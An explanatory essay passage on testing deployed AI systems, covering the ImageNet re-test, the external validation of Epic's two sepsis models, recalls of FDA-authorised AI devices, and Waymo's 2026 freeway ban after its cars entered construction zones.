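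How much reuse matters in practice is less clear. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test pictures for ImageNet, which researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, yet accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old test had overstated how well the models would do on new pictures. But the models that did best on the old pictures generally did best on the new ones too. If the models had merely adapted to the old test, the apparent progress on it should have shrunk or vanished on the new one. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

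### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on their own hospital's patients. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUC of only 0.63, that it caught 33% of patients with sepsis, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 100 patients with sepsis, it therefore missed 67 and flagged about 242 people who did not have sepsis.

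The AUC in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic's figures may have been correct for the hospitals where the company obtained them. But the model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model can score well by following the doctor's suspicion, much as other models relied on shortcuts, but its warning then comes too late to be much help. Beyond sepsis as well, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that the company's models generally had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in its own reports.

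Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed weights everywhere, while the second trains on local data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For comparison, they set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

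| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Visits with sepsis | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

This time the outside results support the developer's reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. On the same patients, the first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site.

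The test also found differences that the AUC alone does not show. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less common among its patients. Out of 1,000 visits in Oregon, about 64 involve sepsis, and the model flags 38 of them plus about 110 visits without sepsis. At MetroHealth, only 18 out of 1,000 involve sepsis, and the model flags 11 of them plus about 40 without sepsis.

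This large study still leaves some gaps. Following Epic's advice, the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also counted patients as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a clinician to order both, which would make the alert look correct. This effect was probably not large, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version arrived, although the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The study did not examine whether the alerts saved lives.

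### Failures that appear in use

Some faults are found only after a product is on sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Branden Lee and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation, which suggests that better testing before authorisation would have caught some of the faults, though those devices may also have differed in other ways. Recalls are an imperfect measure of failure, because a recall may involve only a software fix and unnoticed faults don't lead to recalls.

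Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has an unusually long record of use. Its own analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. An independent study of about 50 million miles also found a lower crash rate, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026) names the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety as its source.

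On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The company says nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

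The crash figures are consistent with the ban. A car that enters a closure without hitting anyone is not counted as an injury crash, even if workers had to jump out of its way. An average can also hide a rare but dangerous situation. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them in a freeway work zone, while driverless cars have 20 over the same distance, three of them in work zones. The driverless cars have 80% fewer crashes overall but three times as many in work zones. Waymo has carried passengers on California's freeways only since November 2025, so freeways may account for a small part of its record. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles may have been driven by a different system from the one now on the road.

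The most serious evidence against Waymo is that its cars drove into construction zones again after it had tried to fix the problem. They had done so in May, and the company paused freeway rides then as well. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It made corrections and gradually resumed freeway service from late July. Whatever tests it ran on those corrections did not establish that the cars would stay out of closures. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrective action works.

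### Who pays, and what happens next

A seller that already has good figures has little to gain from another test. In the sepsis case, university researchers and the hospitals themselves checked Epic's product. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025) found in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* that only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to have done so, which leaves patients at poorer hospitals less protected.

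Small hospitals also have fewer cases to test with. Suppose a hospital wants a model to catch at least 60% of sepsis cases. If the model catches only 50 out of 100, the hospital has good reason to act, because a model that really caught 60% would have only about a 3% chance of doing this badly. If it catches 10 out of 20, that chance rises to 24%, so the result could easily be bad luck. At MetroHealth's rate of sepsis, collecting 100 cases would take about 5,600 visits. Hospitals could pool their results, or sellers could pay into a fund for tests that independent researchers design and publish. Either would spread the cost without letting the seller choose which results people see.

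An update is the most obvious reason to re-test, and the FDA's change plans and American bank guidance both cover changes to a model. But changing a setting can matter as much as changing the version. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from very high to low reasoning effort, its accuracy on a single try fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, and its score for getting all 16 runs right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. An operator who checked only the single-try figure might accept the cheaper setting without realising how much less consistent it was. Moving a system to new surroundings, such as from city streets to freeways, should also trigger a re-test, even if the software stays the same.

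The fairest way to judge an update is to run the old and new versions on the same cases. The four health systems did this by letting the second Epic model send alerts while the first calculated scores silently. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both silently, so that neither could influence treatment, but the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

Whether a bad result should end a model's use depends on what would replace it. If Waymo's crash figures are roughly right, taking its cars off city streets would probably lead to more injuries, because people would drive instead. California restricted the cars only where they had repeatedly failed, which fits the evidence better than a complete ban would. Hospitals had a better replacement for the first Epic model, yet more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, nearly three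 years after the new one came out.

It helps to decide in advance which result will restrict or end a model's use. Waymo described the November events as "largely isolated incidents", and a company can find reasons to see any failure that way. If Waymo and the regulator had agreed in July that one more car in a closed work zone would stop freeway service, they would not have needed to debate in November whether to stop it.
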